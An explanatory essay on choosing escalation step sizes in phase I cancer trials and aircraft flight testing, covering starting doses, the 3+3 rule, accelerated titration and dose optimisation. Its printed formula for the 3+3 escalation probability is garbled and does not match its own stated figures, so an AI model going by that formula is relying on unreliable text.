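# The cost of small escalation steps in drug development and flight testing

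## How are escalation steps chosen, and why do small ones cost more?

Dose escalation in medicine and envelope expansion in aviation are both used to find a safe limit by approaching it from below. In the first trial of a cancer drug, doctors give a low dose to a few patients, watch for side effects, and give a higher dose to the next few. In a flight-test programme, pilots take a new aircraft a little faster and higher than it has flown before, and engineers study the data before the next increase. Nobody knows exactly where the limit is, so the testers start from a point they have reason to think safe and decide at each stage how far to go next.

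Too large a step may injure or kill someone, but too small a step also does harm, though less visibly, because testers need more steps, and each one takes weeks and uses up patients or flights. Rubinstein and Simon's *Phase I Clinical Trial Design* calls this the fundamental conflict of early cancer trials, because raising doses quickly exposes patients to excessive toxicity, while raising them slowly denies patients doses that might work.

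### The starting dose

Experimenters looking for a toxic dose in animals can move up and down around it and overshoot as often as they like. In *Mouse to Man* (1967), Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, ruled that out for people on ethical grounds. Doctors have to start below the right dose and work up. The usual advice in cancer research was to start at a tenth of the highest dose that the most sensitive animal species tolerated. Schneiderman traced that fraction to the personal experience of people who had worked with such drugs. It had no theoretical basis, and how much protection it gives depends on how steeply toxicity rises with dose.

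*Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, 1997) describes the conventional starting dose by the 1990s as a tenth of the LD10, the dose lethal to 10% of animals, in the most sensitive species. Rubinstein and Simon explain that when researchers scale doses to body surface area, the mouse LD10 roughly equals the human maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose at which the rate of dose-limiting toxicity stays under a set limit, often one patient in three. A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect that the trial defines as severe enough to count against raising the dose. A tenth of the LD10 should therefore be about a tenth of the MTD, and five or six increases should finish the trial, but trials often need more. For about a fifth of some 90 drugs, mouse data alone were not enough to predict a safe human dose, which is why testers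 also check a second species.

Newell, Burtles and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation of rodent-only toxicology for early clinical trials with novel cancer therapeutics*, looked back at 25 drugs that Britain's Cancer Research Campaign had taken into first trials. Starting at a tenth of the mouse figure was, or would have been, safe for all of them. In the 20 trials that reached dose-limiting toxicity, the highest dose was a median 35 times the starting dose (range 2.3 to 160). The median trial went through eight dose levels and 34 patients. In 13 later trials of 11 of the same drugs, when doctors already had human results to guide them, the median ratio was only 2.8. Most of a long escalation therefore comes from not yet knowing how people respond to the drug.

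A transcription error in the trial protocol for clomesone, one of the 25 drugs, set its starting dose at little more than a hundredth of the mouse LD10, so the trial went through 19 dose levels, more than any other in the set.

The international guidance ICH S9 now bases the starting dose on severe toxicity instead of death. It allows a tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10% of rodents, or a sixth of the highest dose that is not severely toxic to a non-rodent species. In *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection*, Jessen, Cornwell and colleagues (2023) used records of 92 small-molecule cancer drugs from 12 companies to estimate the effect of starting higher, at the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, with no safety factor. The real trials had needed an average of 5.3 cohorts, the groups of patients who enter at each dose level, and each cohort took about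 9.3 weeks. Where the higher start would have stayed below the maximum tolerated or recommended dose, it would have saved an average of 2.3 cohorts, or about 21 weeks. But 12 of the 66 drugs that allowed the comparison would have started above that limit, four of them by a factor of more than four, with no earlier patients at lower doses to give a warning.

### The ladder and the 3+3 rule

After the starting dose, the standard increases are 100%, 67%, 50% and 40%, then 33% for every later level. Researchers call this the modified Fibonacci ladder. It only loosely resembles Fibonacci's sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), where the increases soon settle at about 60% rather than falling to 33%.

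Schneiderman got the idea from the mathematician Richard Bellman. The tester fixes a lowest dose, a highest possible dose and a number of steps, then spaces the doses by a reversed Fibonacci sequence, so that the steps get smaller towards the top. In an older proposal the steps grew, and many physicians thought it too likely to reach a very toxic dose. Schneiderman liked the caution of Bellman's scheme but noted that if patients reach the "highest possible" dose without toxicity, the tester has to invent a new maximum, and the next jump will probably be larger than the last. The modern ladder avoids this by continuing with 33% increases for as long as necessary. It is less cautious than Bellman's version, though, because only the percentages shrink, while the amount of drug added at each step keeps growing.

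Trials labelled "modified Fibonacci" raise doses at very different rates. Penel and Kramar (2012) reviewed 81 such trials in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?* The median doses were close to the textbook ones, at 15.8 times the starting dose on the eighth level and 19.5 times on the ninth. But by the fifth level, one trial had reached only 1.2 times its starting dose and another had reached 33 times.

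The ladder fixes the doses. A separate rule, the 3+3 design, decides when to climb. Simon and colleagues set it out as follows:

- Three patients enter at a dose level, and doctors watch them through one course of treatment before anyone else enters.
- If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients enter at the same dose, and the climb resumes only if none of the new three has one.
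- If two or more do, the dose is too high. Three more patients enter one level down, unless six have already had that dose.

The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which fewer than a third of patients had a dose-limiting toxicity. Researchers in Europe and Japan instead use the term for the next dose level up, which proved too toxic, according to *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009).

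The rule tests at most six patients at each dose, so it sometimes gives the wrong result. If the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity at a dose is p, the chance that the trial goes on to a higher dose is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. The first term covers no toxicity in three patients, and the second covers one in the first three followed by none in the next three. The chance is 91% at a true rate of 10% and 8% at a true rate of 60%, which matches Rubinstein and Simon's figures. The outcome is less certain at rates in between. At a dose that would cause dose-limiting toxicity in one patient in three, the trial still goes higher about 43% of the time.

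### Envelope expansion

An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and angles within which it can fly safely. Envelope expansion means flying step by step towards the edges of that range to locate them. A test point is one planned condition at which the test team takes data, and a build-up point is an easier one that it flies first. *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives build-up as the standard example of a measure that makes a hazard less likely. A spin-recovery parachute, by contrast, only makes the outcome less severe.

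The X-59, an experimental jet designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, is a recent case. NASA planned to start the second flight at about 230 mph and 12,000 feet, a condition already flown on the first, and then go to 260 mph at 20,000 feet (NASA, 2026). The goal was 925 mph, or Mach 1.4, at 55,000 feet. After the 25th flight, in August, NASA reported that the aircraft had reached that goal fairly early in the schedule, and that much of the remaining work had gone into testing the rest of its range of speeds and altitudes, including low, slow flight (NASA, 2026). Between flights the team reviewed the data, which closely matched its computer predictions of loads and stability.

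Flight testers therefore have a detailed model of where trouble should begin, which doctors in a first trial mostly lack. They also have more conditions to test, because a flight envelope has several dimensions and a dose has only one. A team that halves its steps in both speed and altitude needs about four times as many points to cover the whole area. The less a team trusts its estimates, the smaller its steps must be. Tests for flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing, use small increments because engineers often have low confidence in their measures of stability, according to Lind, Brenner and Freudinger in *Improved Flight Test Procedures for Flutter Clearance*.

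### The arithmetic of a climb

Suppose the limit is R times the starting dose and each step multiplies the dose by k. After n steps the dose is kⁿ times the starting dose, so it reaches the limit when n = ln(R)/ln(k). Each step requires a cohort and a waiting period. The last dose below the limit may be only just below it, so the next one can overshoot to as much as k times the limit.

The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the limit and the starting level. A limit ten times higher adds about three steps if each step doubles the level, and about eight if each step raises it by 33%.

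If R = 20, the modified Fibonacci doses, as multiples of the starting dose, are 1, 2, 3.3, 5, 7, 9.3, 12.4, 16.5 and 22. Eight of these are below the limit, so testing them with three patients each takes 24 patients. Doubling gives doses of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Five of these are below the limit, so testing them with one patient each takes five patients. The table compares these two schemes with some others, assuming that no toxicity appears below the limit and that each cohort takes 9.3 weeks, the figure Jessen and colleagues found.

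| Increase per step | Levels below the limit | Patients, three per level | Patients, one per level | Weeks below the limit | First dose above the limit (limit = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 96 | 32 | 298 | 21.1 |
| 33% | 11 | 33 | 11 | 102 | 23.0 |
| 40% | 9 | 27 | 9 | 84 | 20.7 |
| Modified Fibonacci | 8 | 24 | 8 | 74 | 22 |
| 100% (doubling) | 5 | 15 | 5 | 47 | 32 |

Most of the fall from 24 patients to five comes from smaller cohorts rather than bigger dose steps. Doubling the dose at each step while keeping three patients per level takes 15 patients, a saving of nine. Keeping the original eight levels but treating one patient at each takes eight patients, a saving of 16. Bigger steps save more time, however. Going from eight levels to five saves about 28 weeks, whereas a smaller cohort saves only the time it takes to recruit the other two patients, since doctors have to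 watch one patient for as long as they would watch three. Accelerated titration, the best-known reform of the standard design, makes both changes.

They also carry different risks. A bigger step goes further past the limit, to 32 in this example instead of 22. A smaller cohort makes it easier to pass the limit without noticing. At a dose that harms one patient in three, there is a 67% chance that a single patient has no dose-limiting toxicity, and a 30% chance that none of three patients does.

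The table overstates how much doubling saves. Doubling shows only that the limit lies between 16 and 32, while the ladder places it between 16.5 and 22. To narrow the range about as much, the doubling trial has to go back and test a middle dose, around 22 or 23, with a full cohort, which reduces its saving from three levels to two.

### What a small step buys

The first benefit of smaller steps is less overshoot, but the returns diminish quickly. When R is 20, going from doubling to 40% steps cuts the worst overshoot from 100% to 40% and adds four levels. Going from 40% to 10% steps cuts it by another 30 points and adds 23 more levels. Simon and colleagues, who used constant 40% steps in their work, doubted that finer steps mean much. Patients differ so widely in how they handle a drug that a trial can seldom determine the dose for a given effect more precisely than that.

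Overshoot can also exceed k if the testers don't recognise the limit when they cross it, and a 3+3 trial that has just crossed it will quite often escalate again. This second mistake raises the dose from 22 to 29 on the ladder and from 32 to 64 with doubling, although toxicity should be harder to miss at 32.

Smaller steps also give more warning of harm. Suppose that milder side effects begin at half the limit. Steps of 33% put two or three dose levels between that point and the limit, doubling puts one there, and a fourfold step has an even chance of skipping the range. This is why an old rule of thumb makes sense. According to *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy*, a 1978 review, many investigators thought it safe to keep doubling the dose as long as the previous one had produced no toxicity, and took smaller steps once mild toxicity appeared. The rule works only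 if a drug causes mild side effects before severe ones, and if the mild ones appear before the next patient is dosed. Where harm is sudden or late, smaller steps give little warning, and waiting longer between steps may help more.

### Four kinds of cost

Against these benefits stand costs that fall on different people.

Small steps can harm people in the test. Patients at the lower dose levels may get a subtherapeutic dose, one not expected to act against the disease. Simon and colleagues note that most of these patients would not have benefited even at the maximum tolerated dose, but that a much lower dose probably reduces whatever chance they had. In flight testing, smaller steps mean more flights, and each one carries some risk for the pilot.

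Small steps also make people wait longer for the result. If the drug works and nothing else delays it, finishing a trial 28 weeks sooner could get the drug to every later patient 28 weeks sooner. If the drug fails, those patients lose much less from the delay, though it may still postpone whatever the same doctors would have tested next.

Small steps also require more money and time from whoever runs the programme. Each dose level adds a couple of months of clinic staffing and monitoring. Each of the X-59's first 25 flights needed a second aircraft to fly alongside and people to review the data before the next one.

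Finally, when the budget is fixed, small steps reduce what testers can learn. In a trial with 34 patients, the median that Newell and colleagues found, the low rungs of the R = 20 ladder use 24 patients, which leaves ten for everything the trial still has to find out at the limit and above it. Doubling the dose with one patient at each level leaves 29. Le Tourneau and colleagues likewise object that the 3+3 design gives many patients low doses and few patients anything near the dose that goes forward to the next trial. Among 21 cancer drugs that were first tested in humans with this design and later won US approval, more than half went through six or more dose levels in that first trial. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, went through 14.

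## Who loses when cancer doses climb slowly?

Before accelerated designs arrived in the late 1990s, more than half the patients in first trials of cancer drugs got doses well below the doses the trials were meant to find. For 45 drugs tested in such trials between 1977 and 1989, the median maximum tolerated dose was 20 times the starting dose, and reaching it took a median of eight dose levels. The ratio ranged from below 1, where the starting dose was already too high, to 433. Drugs that first harmed blood cells took a median of 5.5 steps, compared with nine for drugs whose limiting side effects were in other organs. Response records for 21 of these drugs cover 1,110 patients, of whom 634 (57%) received doses below the three highest.

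*Clinical benefit in Phase-I trials of novel molecularly targeted agents* (Postel-Vinay, Arkenau and colleagues, 2009) cites a similar estimate, that up to 60% of patients in the chemotherapy era may have had subtherapeutic doses. The paper's own data, from trials at Britain's Royal Marsden Hospital in 2005 and 2006, look better. Of 135 patients, 21% received up to a third of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), 16% received between a third and two-thirds, and 63% received more. Nine of the 15 trials used accelerated titration. Most trials also added patients at the MTD after it was established, which raises the share of patients on high doses without shortening the escalation.

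All these counts measure how far a dose was from the highest one. They don't show whether it was too low to work.

### Would a higher dose have helped?

A patient loses by getting a low dose only if a higher dose of the same drug would have helped, and most drugs in early trials fail at every dose. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics* followed 120 cancer drugs, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 13 of them within eight years.

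The odds are even worse for an individual patient. *Proportion of Patients in Phase 1 Oncology Trials Receiving Treatments* (2019) randomly sampled 1,000 registered phase I cancer trials begun between 2005 and 2010, with 32,582 patients. Of these patients, 386 (1.2%) got a treatment that the FDA later approved for their type of cancer at the dose they had received. The number rises to 1,168 (3.6%) when treatments recommended by a leading set of US clinical guidelines are included. Published estimates of the rate of serious side effects in such trials range from 10% to 19%.

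This count doesn't separate people who had too little of a good drug from those who had a bad drug, or a good drug that suited a different cancer. The last two groups are probably much larger. Trials that used biological markers had about 4.5 times the proportion of patients on a later-approved drug, which is hard to attribute to dosing. In phase II trials, where patients generally get the dose selected in phase I, about one in six received a therapy that was later approved, according to Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025). Better dosing may explain some of the increase from phase I, but phase I also eliminates many of the worst drugs.

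Jonathan Kimmelman, a biomedical ethicist at McGill University, told Healio that scientific value, not the prospect of getting an effective drug, justifies the risk of a phase I trial. On that view, the main concern is patients treated at a dose level from which nobody learned anything, whether or not the drug could have helped them.

### The case from chemotherapy

The belief that low doses waste a patient's chance comes from chemotherapy. Those drugs poison both healthy and cancerous cells, so a dose that causes side effects is probably acting on the tumour too. In laboratory cultures, higher doses also generally kill more cancer cells. In The Cancer Letter's *Oncologists, advocates, FDA call for an end to MTD*, the oncologist Richard Goldberg recalled that founders of the field such as Emil Freireich and Vincent DeVita believed in giving as much as a patient could recover from.

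Results from the 1,110 patients also suggest that higher doses work better, but they don't settle the question. Cancer shrank substantially or disappeared in 17 of the 476 patients given the three highest doses (3.6%) and 12 of the 634 given lower doses (1.9%). If dose made no difference, a gap this large would still turn up about 8% of the time. If the patients on lower doses had responded at the higher rate, there would have been about 11 more responses, or one for every 60 patients. A study would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

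*Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials* (Hazim, Mills and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1991 analysis of 228 trials, mainly of chemotherapy. In those trials, responses were most common at 81% to 120% of the dose recommended for phase II and less common above that range, possibly because of toxicity.

*Sample Size Calculation in Dose Optimization Trials* describes a randomised trial of cabazitaxel, a chemotherapy drug for prostate cancer, that compared the approved dose with one a fifth lower. The lower dose kept at least half of the survival benefit, which was the standard the trial had set, but secondary measures favoured the higher dose. Even a modest cut may therefore have reduced the benefit to patients. The lowest doses in a phase I trial, however, are much further below the approved dose.

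Some patients do respond at low doses. *Dose-Levels and First Signs of Efficacy* covers 317 phase I trials published between 1997 and 2009, most of them of chemotherapy alone. Trials that reached a maximum tolerated dose usually did so at the fifth dose level, but among the 170 trials that reported where the first sign of efficacy appeared, the median was the first level. The first level is also tested before the others, so this doesn't mean it helps as many patients as the fifth.

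### Do targeted drugs follow the same rule?

Most newer cancer drugs target a molecule that the cancer depends on. Once a drug has blocked nearly all of its target, a higher dose may add side effects but little benefit, so the best dose could be far below the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

*Phase I oncology studies* (Jain, Lee and colleagues, 2010) examined whether patients on low doses of targeted drugs do worse. It covered 683 patients in 24 consecutive trials at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, 97.7% of whom received targeted drugs. It compared patients on up to 25% of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) with those on 25% to 75% and those on 75% or more. Among patients treated at or below the MTD, 32.9% of the low-dose group and 25.2% of the high-dose group were still on treatment at three months (P = 0.08). The low-dose group also did at least as well on tumour response, time without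 progression and survival.

Time on treatment favours low doses, because people stop for side effects as well as for tumour growth. Survival doesn't have that problem, but the trials didn't randomise patients to doses. The low-dose patients joined earlier in each trial, and doctors may send different people to the first cohort of an unknown drug than to a later cohort, when they have heard that some patients responded. The 24 trials also tested different drugs, and the trials with long dose escalations supplied more of the low-dose patients.

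The Royal Marsden results are less clear than their summary suggests. The share of patients whose cancer had not progressed at three months was 21% in the lowest dose band, 50% in the middle and 31% at the top. Postel-Vinay and colleagues found no significant trend (P = 0.9) and concluded that patients well below the MTD can benefit. But the lowest band also had the shortest median time to progression, at six weeks against 13 and 10 in the others. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if a drug needs a third of its MTD to work and works no better at higher doses. It could also be due to chance, since the lowest band had 28 patients and the whole study had only five tumour responses.

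The drugs may instead have done nothing at any dose, a possibility the team raised themselves. To address it, they compared how fast each patient's cancer progressed before and during the trial. In patients whose disease stayed under control for more than six months, the cancer took about three times as long to progress on the trial drug as it had before. But the team had selected these patients because their cancers stayed under control, so the ratio was bound to be high.

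Hazim and colleagues analyzed far more responses. They collected 175 trials of single drugs published between late 2015 and late 2018, and 2,506 patients in 93 of these had a known dose and outcome. The table gives response rates by dose, with each dose shown as a percentage of the one recommended for phase II.

| Drug type | Up to 40% | 41–80% | 81–120% | Above 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 12% (57 of 491) | 17% (95 of 562) | 23% (272 of 1,206) | 29% (71 of 247) |
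| Small-molecule inhibitors | 21% (32 of 155) | 23% (61 of 270) | 24% (148 of 620) | 34% (60 of 175) |
| Targeted antibodies | 5% (11 of 209) | 13% (24 of 189) | 23% (86 of 369) | 15% (7 of 46) |
| Immunotherapy | 19% (12 of 64) | 19% (7 of 37) | 23% (31 of 133) | 40% (2 of 5) |
| Vaccines and cell therapy | 4% (2 of 49) | 0% (0 of 22) | 13% (3 of 24) | 0% (0 of 7) |

Dose has an effect overall. The effect is steep for antibodies, but for small-molecule inhibitors it is nearly flat until the dose exceeds the recommended one.

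Pooling patients this way can make response rates seem to rise with dose when they don't, though. Hazim and colleagues point out that when a drug produces responses, researchers tend to enlarge its trial. That is how 14% of their patients (1,040 of 7,330) could respond when the median trial had a response rate of 5%. The extra patients usually get a dose close to the recommended one. In a hypothetical example, one drug shrinks tumours in 40% of patients at any dose, and another never does. Each trial treats ten people at low doses. The first then adds 40 at the recommended dose, and the second adds five. In the pooled data, 20% of low-dose patients respond, against 36% of those at the recommended dose, even though dose had no effect on the response rate of either drug.

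Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021), in *Is more better?*, avoided this by looking for a trend inside each trial. They fitted a curve that could rise, fall or level off to each series of doses in 115 papers from 2008 to 2014, and measured how much the estimated rate of toxicity or tumour response changed between the lowest and highest dose. Dose-limiting toxicity increased with dose in most of 155 series. In the 93 series with data on tumour response, the changes in response rate clustered around zero, even for chemotherapy.

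The trials may have been too small to show response rates rising with dose. Brock and colleagues answer that the trials were large enough to show toxicity rising, but this is only partly convincing. Trials raise the dose until toxicity appears, so measured toxicity has to rise, and Brock and colleagues concede that this may exaggerate the trend. A trial of a few dozen people would not detect a rise in response rate from 2% to 4%. Brock and colleagues also had almost no survival data by dose. Their result covers only the doses that trials tested, and any drug must stop working at a low enough dose.

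The firmest evidence concerns single drugs. Brock and colleagues describe a randomised lung cancer trial of pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy, in which 345 patients received 2 mg per kilogram and 346 received 10 mg per kilogram. Survival and response were very similar in the two groups, and both did better than patients on chemotherapy. For this drug, at least, patients on the lower dose lost little or nothing.

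### What a patient stands to lose

Patients in early cancer trials have usually had a small chance of responding to treatment. Chihara, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Early drug development in solid tumours* that response rates in trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute were 4.2% in 1974–82 and 10.6% in 1991–2002. Those figures include blood cancers, which tend to respond better. For solid tumours alone, the rate rose from 9.6% in 2000–05 to 18.0% in 2013–19.

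Treatment killed 93 of the 13,847 patients in the solid-tumour trials, or 0.7%, and that rate didn't change significantly over the two decades. Another 1,018 died of other causes while on the trial treatment, bringing total deaths to 8.0% of patients.

The 18% overstates what an untested drug offers. More than two-thirds of these trials combined several drugs, some of them already approved. The response rate was 15.8% for combinations and 3.5% for single drugs. *Barriers in phase I cancer clinical trials referrals and enrollment* reports a 4.8% response rate for drugs in first-in-human trials during 1991–2002, less than half the overall rate for those years.

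At response rates of 3.5% to 4.8%, the 24 patients treated below the limit in a standard 20-fold climb would together lose about one response, even if their doses had no effect. The five in the doubling scheme would lose about a fifth of one. Responses are also often short, with a median length of 3.3 months in the trials that Hazim and colleagues studied.

But the loss varies from drug to drug, which an average doesn't show. If a drug works in 40% of patients at full dose and in none at lower doses, those same 24 people have nearly ten fewer responses than they would at full dose. Nobody knows when the trial starts whether the drug is like this.

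### Project Optimus and the word "subtherapeutic"

The FDA now holds that the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) was the wrong target for many modern cancer drugs. In 2021 it announced an initiative to change how companies choose doses. According to the FDA's *Project Optimus* page, a badly chosen dose can cause more toxicity with no more benefit, lead patients to give up a drug that was working, and do lasting harm that rules out later treatments.

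*Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains the FDA's reasoning. Looking for the maximum tolerated dose made sense for chemotherapy, where effect rose steeply with dose and patients had few alternatives. Targeted drugs often work about as well at lower doses, and people take them for months or years, so even mild diarrhoea can make them stop. The guidance recommends that companies compare several doses before approval, preferably in a randomised trial. The trial should be big enough to judge safety and activity at each dose, but it doesn't have to prove that one dose beats another. The FDA also suggests hiding the dose from patients and doctors, who may expect more from a higher one. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't cover the starting dose of a first trial.

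It is uncertain how many cancer drugs were approved at too high a dose. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports that the doses of 21 new cancer drugs, 15% of those approved between 2010 and 2022, needed re-evaluation after approval because of safety concerns. In a similar count, 29 of 165 drugs did. An order to test a lower dose doesn't prove that the lower dose is better, but drugs without such an order may also have been approved at too high a dose.

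Individual cases are better evidence. Mark Ratain, a University of Chicago oncologist, told The Cancer Letter that 25 mg of temsirolimus worked as well as 250 mg. Seven years after regorafenib, a bowel cancer drug, was approved, a study found similar activity and fewer side effects at a reduced dose. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* describes a pilot study of ibrutinib, a leukaemia drug, in which a third of the recommended dose blocked the drug's target about as well as the full dose. This evidence is weaker because it measures the effect on the target, not on the patient. FDA officials have also suggested that doses based on the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) may have contributed to worse survival in trials of PI3K inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs.

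Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, shows how hard it is to lower a dose after approval. The FDA approved it at 960 mg a day and ordered its maker, Amgen, to compare that with 240 mg. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, 2026) reports that doses above 240 mg don't increase the amount of drug in the blood but do cause more side effects, especially diarrhoea. The comparison didn't show that 960 mg was better on the measure the FDA had chosen, but the FDA and Amgen kept that dose. This result doesn't prove that the two doses work equally well, and Lichter and Ratain lead a group that campaigns against overdosing. Still, the paper's criticism of divarasib, a newer drug for the same mutation, seems fair. Its developers took 400 mg forward although tumours had shrunk at doses as low as 50 mg, and the published data don't establish that patients need the higher dose.

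All this makes "subtherapeutic" a slippery word. On the 20-fold ladder, where doses go 1, 2, 3.3, 5 and so on, all 24 patients below the limit have a subtherapeutic dose if the drug works only at the limit. If it reaches full effect at a quarter of the limit, nine do, and the other 15 get the whole benefit with less toxicity. If a tenth is enough, as it apparently was for temsirolimus, only the first three patients miss out. (Some immune-activating antibodies start so low that their first doses are subtherapeutic on any definition.)

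The lower doses also become more useful, because finding the lowest fully effective dose requires good data on them, whereas a trial meant only to find the MTD uses them mainly to show that the dose can go higher. The FDA suggests adding patients at lower dose levels for this purpose. That doesn't justify smaller steps. *Optimizing Dosing in Oncology Drug Development* (2021), a Friends of Cancer Research paper with contributors from the FDA and drug companies, recommends comparing doses two to three times apart, so that the amounts of drug in patients' blood don't overlap. Doubling gives that spacing, but the 33% steps near the top of the standard ladder are much too small.

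### Patients who come later

The phase I trials that Chihara and colleagues studied took a median of 1,517 days, a little over four years. Dose escalation was probably a small part of that. In the company trials that Jessen and colleagues examined, it took about 49 weeks on average, which is under a quarter of that median, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of trials differ a good deal. Those 49 weeks would be about 12% of a total development time of eight years, and the 28 weeks that doubling can save would be about 7%.

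Those weeks could still matter more than what happens to the patients in the trial. Suppose an approved drug gives 10,000 people a year an extra three months of life each. If it arrives 28 weeks sooner, about 5,400 more people get it, gaining some 1,350 years in total. Only about one in nine drugs that enter testing is approved within eight years, so the expected gain per drug tested is nearer 145 years. The trial's low-dose patients stood to lose about one response between them, lasting perhaps a few months.

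The example favors faster escalation. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics* rated only four of its 13 approved drugs as having intermediate or substantial value. The example also assumes that each week saved during escalation brings approval a week closer, but a company may start its next trial before the first one finishes, or wait months for money or a manufacturing slot. Even if only a tenth of the time saved led to earlier approval, though, later patients would gain more than the trial's patients had at stake.

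A faster climb can also hurt those later patients if it leads to the wrong dose. Ratain, Lichter and colleagues complained in The Cancer Letter that companies had focused on finding the maximum tolerated dose as fast as possible and taking it straight into the trials for approval. Dose studies done after approval take around five years, and patients keep taking the original dose in the meantime. In a survey of 1,221 people with metastatic breast cancer, 43% had skipped at least one treatment because of side effects. Comparing doses in a randomised trial before approval also takes time, possibly more than a faster climb saves. Friends of Cancer Research reply that companies can plan for this trial early, and that it may spare them regulatory holds and extra studies later.

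## What does accelerated titration change, and has it worked?

Accelerated titration speeds up the early part of a dose escalation, where toxicity is unlikely, and keeps the standard rule for the later part. Doctors treat one patient at each dose level, usually doubling the dose each time, and switch to groups of three and smaller steps when side effects appear. They may raise the dose of a patient who has tolerated the previous one, which the standard design usually forbids. Simon and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US National Cancer Institute, proposed the method in 1997. They wanted to treat fewer people at low doses, finish trials sooner and learn more about how much patients differ. Their evidence that the method would achieve these aims came from computer simulations.

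### The four designs

Simon and colleagues graded each patient's worst side effect in each course of treatment. Grade 0–1 means none or mild, grade 2 moderate, grade 3 dose-limiting and grade 4 unacceptable. They then compared four designs:

- **Design 1** is the standard 3+3 rule with 40% steps. Doctors never raise a patient's own dose, and they lower it after a dose-limiting toxicity.
- **Design 2** keeps the 40% steps but starts with one patient per level. This fast phase ends when one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity in the first course, or when a second patient has a moderate one. Two more patients then join at that dose, and the trial continues as design 1.
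- **Design 3** takes two 40% steps at a time during the fast phase, which nearly doubles the dose (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96).
- **Design 4** also doubles the dose, but side effects in any course, not just the first, count towards ending the fast phase.

Designs 2 to 4 also allow intrapatient escalation. A patient with no more than mild toxicity gets a higher dose in the next course, a patient with moderate toxicity stays at the same dose, and a patient with dose-limiting toxicity goes down a step.

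The fast phase continues after the first moderate side effect because people with advanced cancer are often ill for other reasons, so doctors can't easily tell whether the drug caused it. This means the dose can double once more after a real warning. *Accelerated Titration Designs* (Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein, 2006) describes an extra safeguard for design 4. After the first moderate side effect, the fast phase can go on only if two other patients have taken that dose or a higher one without a moderate side effect. Simon and colleagues had suggested this for trials in which patients stay for fewer courses, since there are then fewer warnings from later treatment.

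### How the simulation worked

Records of past trials couldn't show directly what a different design would have done. Simon and colleagues therefore fitted a model of toxicity to 20 real trials of nine drugs and used it to generate imaginary patients. For each patient and course, the model gives a toxicity score:

y = log(d + αD) + b + e

Here d is the dose in that course and D is the total dose the patient received in earlier courses. The number α sets how much those earlier doses add to the score, so toxicity doesn't build up if α = 0. The term b is the patient's sensitivity to the drug, and e is random variation from one course to the next. Three thresholds turn the score into a grade. A score below the first means at most mild toxicity, and a score above the third means grade 4.

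Because the model uses the logarithm of the dose, the distance between two thresholds corresponds to a ratio of doses. In one trial of the drug chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the thresholds for moderate and dose-limiting toxicity were 4.6 steps apart, where each step is a 40% increase in dose. A patient at the first threshold would therefore have needed nearly five times the dose to reach the second.

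The team ran each design 1,000 times for each of the 20 trials. The trials varied widely. The dose that gave the average patient an even chance of at least moderate toxicity was about three times the starting dose in one trial and about 500 times in another. Only three trials showed substantial cumulative toxicity.

However, the 20 trials weren't a random sample. The team had first picked them for a related study because their plans included nonstandard escalation. Even so, only 9.5% of the patients had their own dose raised, so the simulated results for intrapatient escalation depend heavily on the model's formula being right.

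### One simulated trial

Simon and colleagues published the full record of one simulated trial of design 4, based on the chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide data. Level 1 is the starting dose, and each later level is 40% higher than the one before.

The first patient took level 1, then level 3, then level 5, with no more than mild side effects. The second started at level 3 while the first was on her second course, and the third started at level 5. The fourth patient had the first moderate side effect, at level 9 in her second course. The sixth had another at level 11 in her first course, and this ended the fast phase. By then six patients had covered a 29-fold range of doses. The standard design would have treated 30 patients at the ten levels below level 11.

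Under design 3, the fourth patient's reaction wouldn't have counted, because it came in a second course. The sixth patient's reaction would have been only the first warning. The seventh patient would have started at level 13, about twice the dose at which the sixth became ill. Under design 4, the seventh patient started at level 11.

From there the trial went up one level at a time, with three patients at each level. At level 15, one patient had a grade 3 reaction and another had a grade 4 reaction in their first courses, so three more patients started at level 14. None of those three had a dose-limiting toxicity in the first course. Level 14, about 79 times the starting dose, became the recommended dose. The trial took 26 patients.

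Five of the 26 patients had a grade 3 or 4 reaction at some point. Three of those reactions came after doctors had raised the patient's own dose. One was a grade 4 reaction in a patient who had started safely at level 14 and moved up to level 15, which had just proved too toxic for new patients.

Because the simulated trial followed patients through several doses, Simon and colleagues could also estimate how the suitable dose varied between patients. They fitted their model to the 26 records and estimated that level 16 or 17 might suit an average patient, level 19 a tolerant one and level 14 or 15 a sensitive one. The dose at level 19 is more than five times the dose at level 14, so any single dose would be too high for some people and too low for others. Cumulative toxicity was harder to estimate from the data. The estimate of α was zero, which was correct, but the 90% confidence interval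 ran up to 0.67, higher than the value in any of the 20 real trials. Nine years later, Dancey and colleagues reported that trial teams still rarely used models of this kind.

### Patients spared and patients harmed

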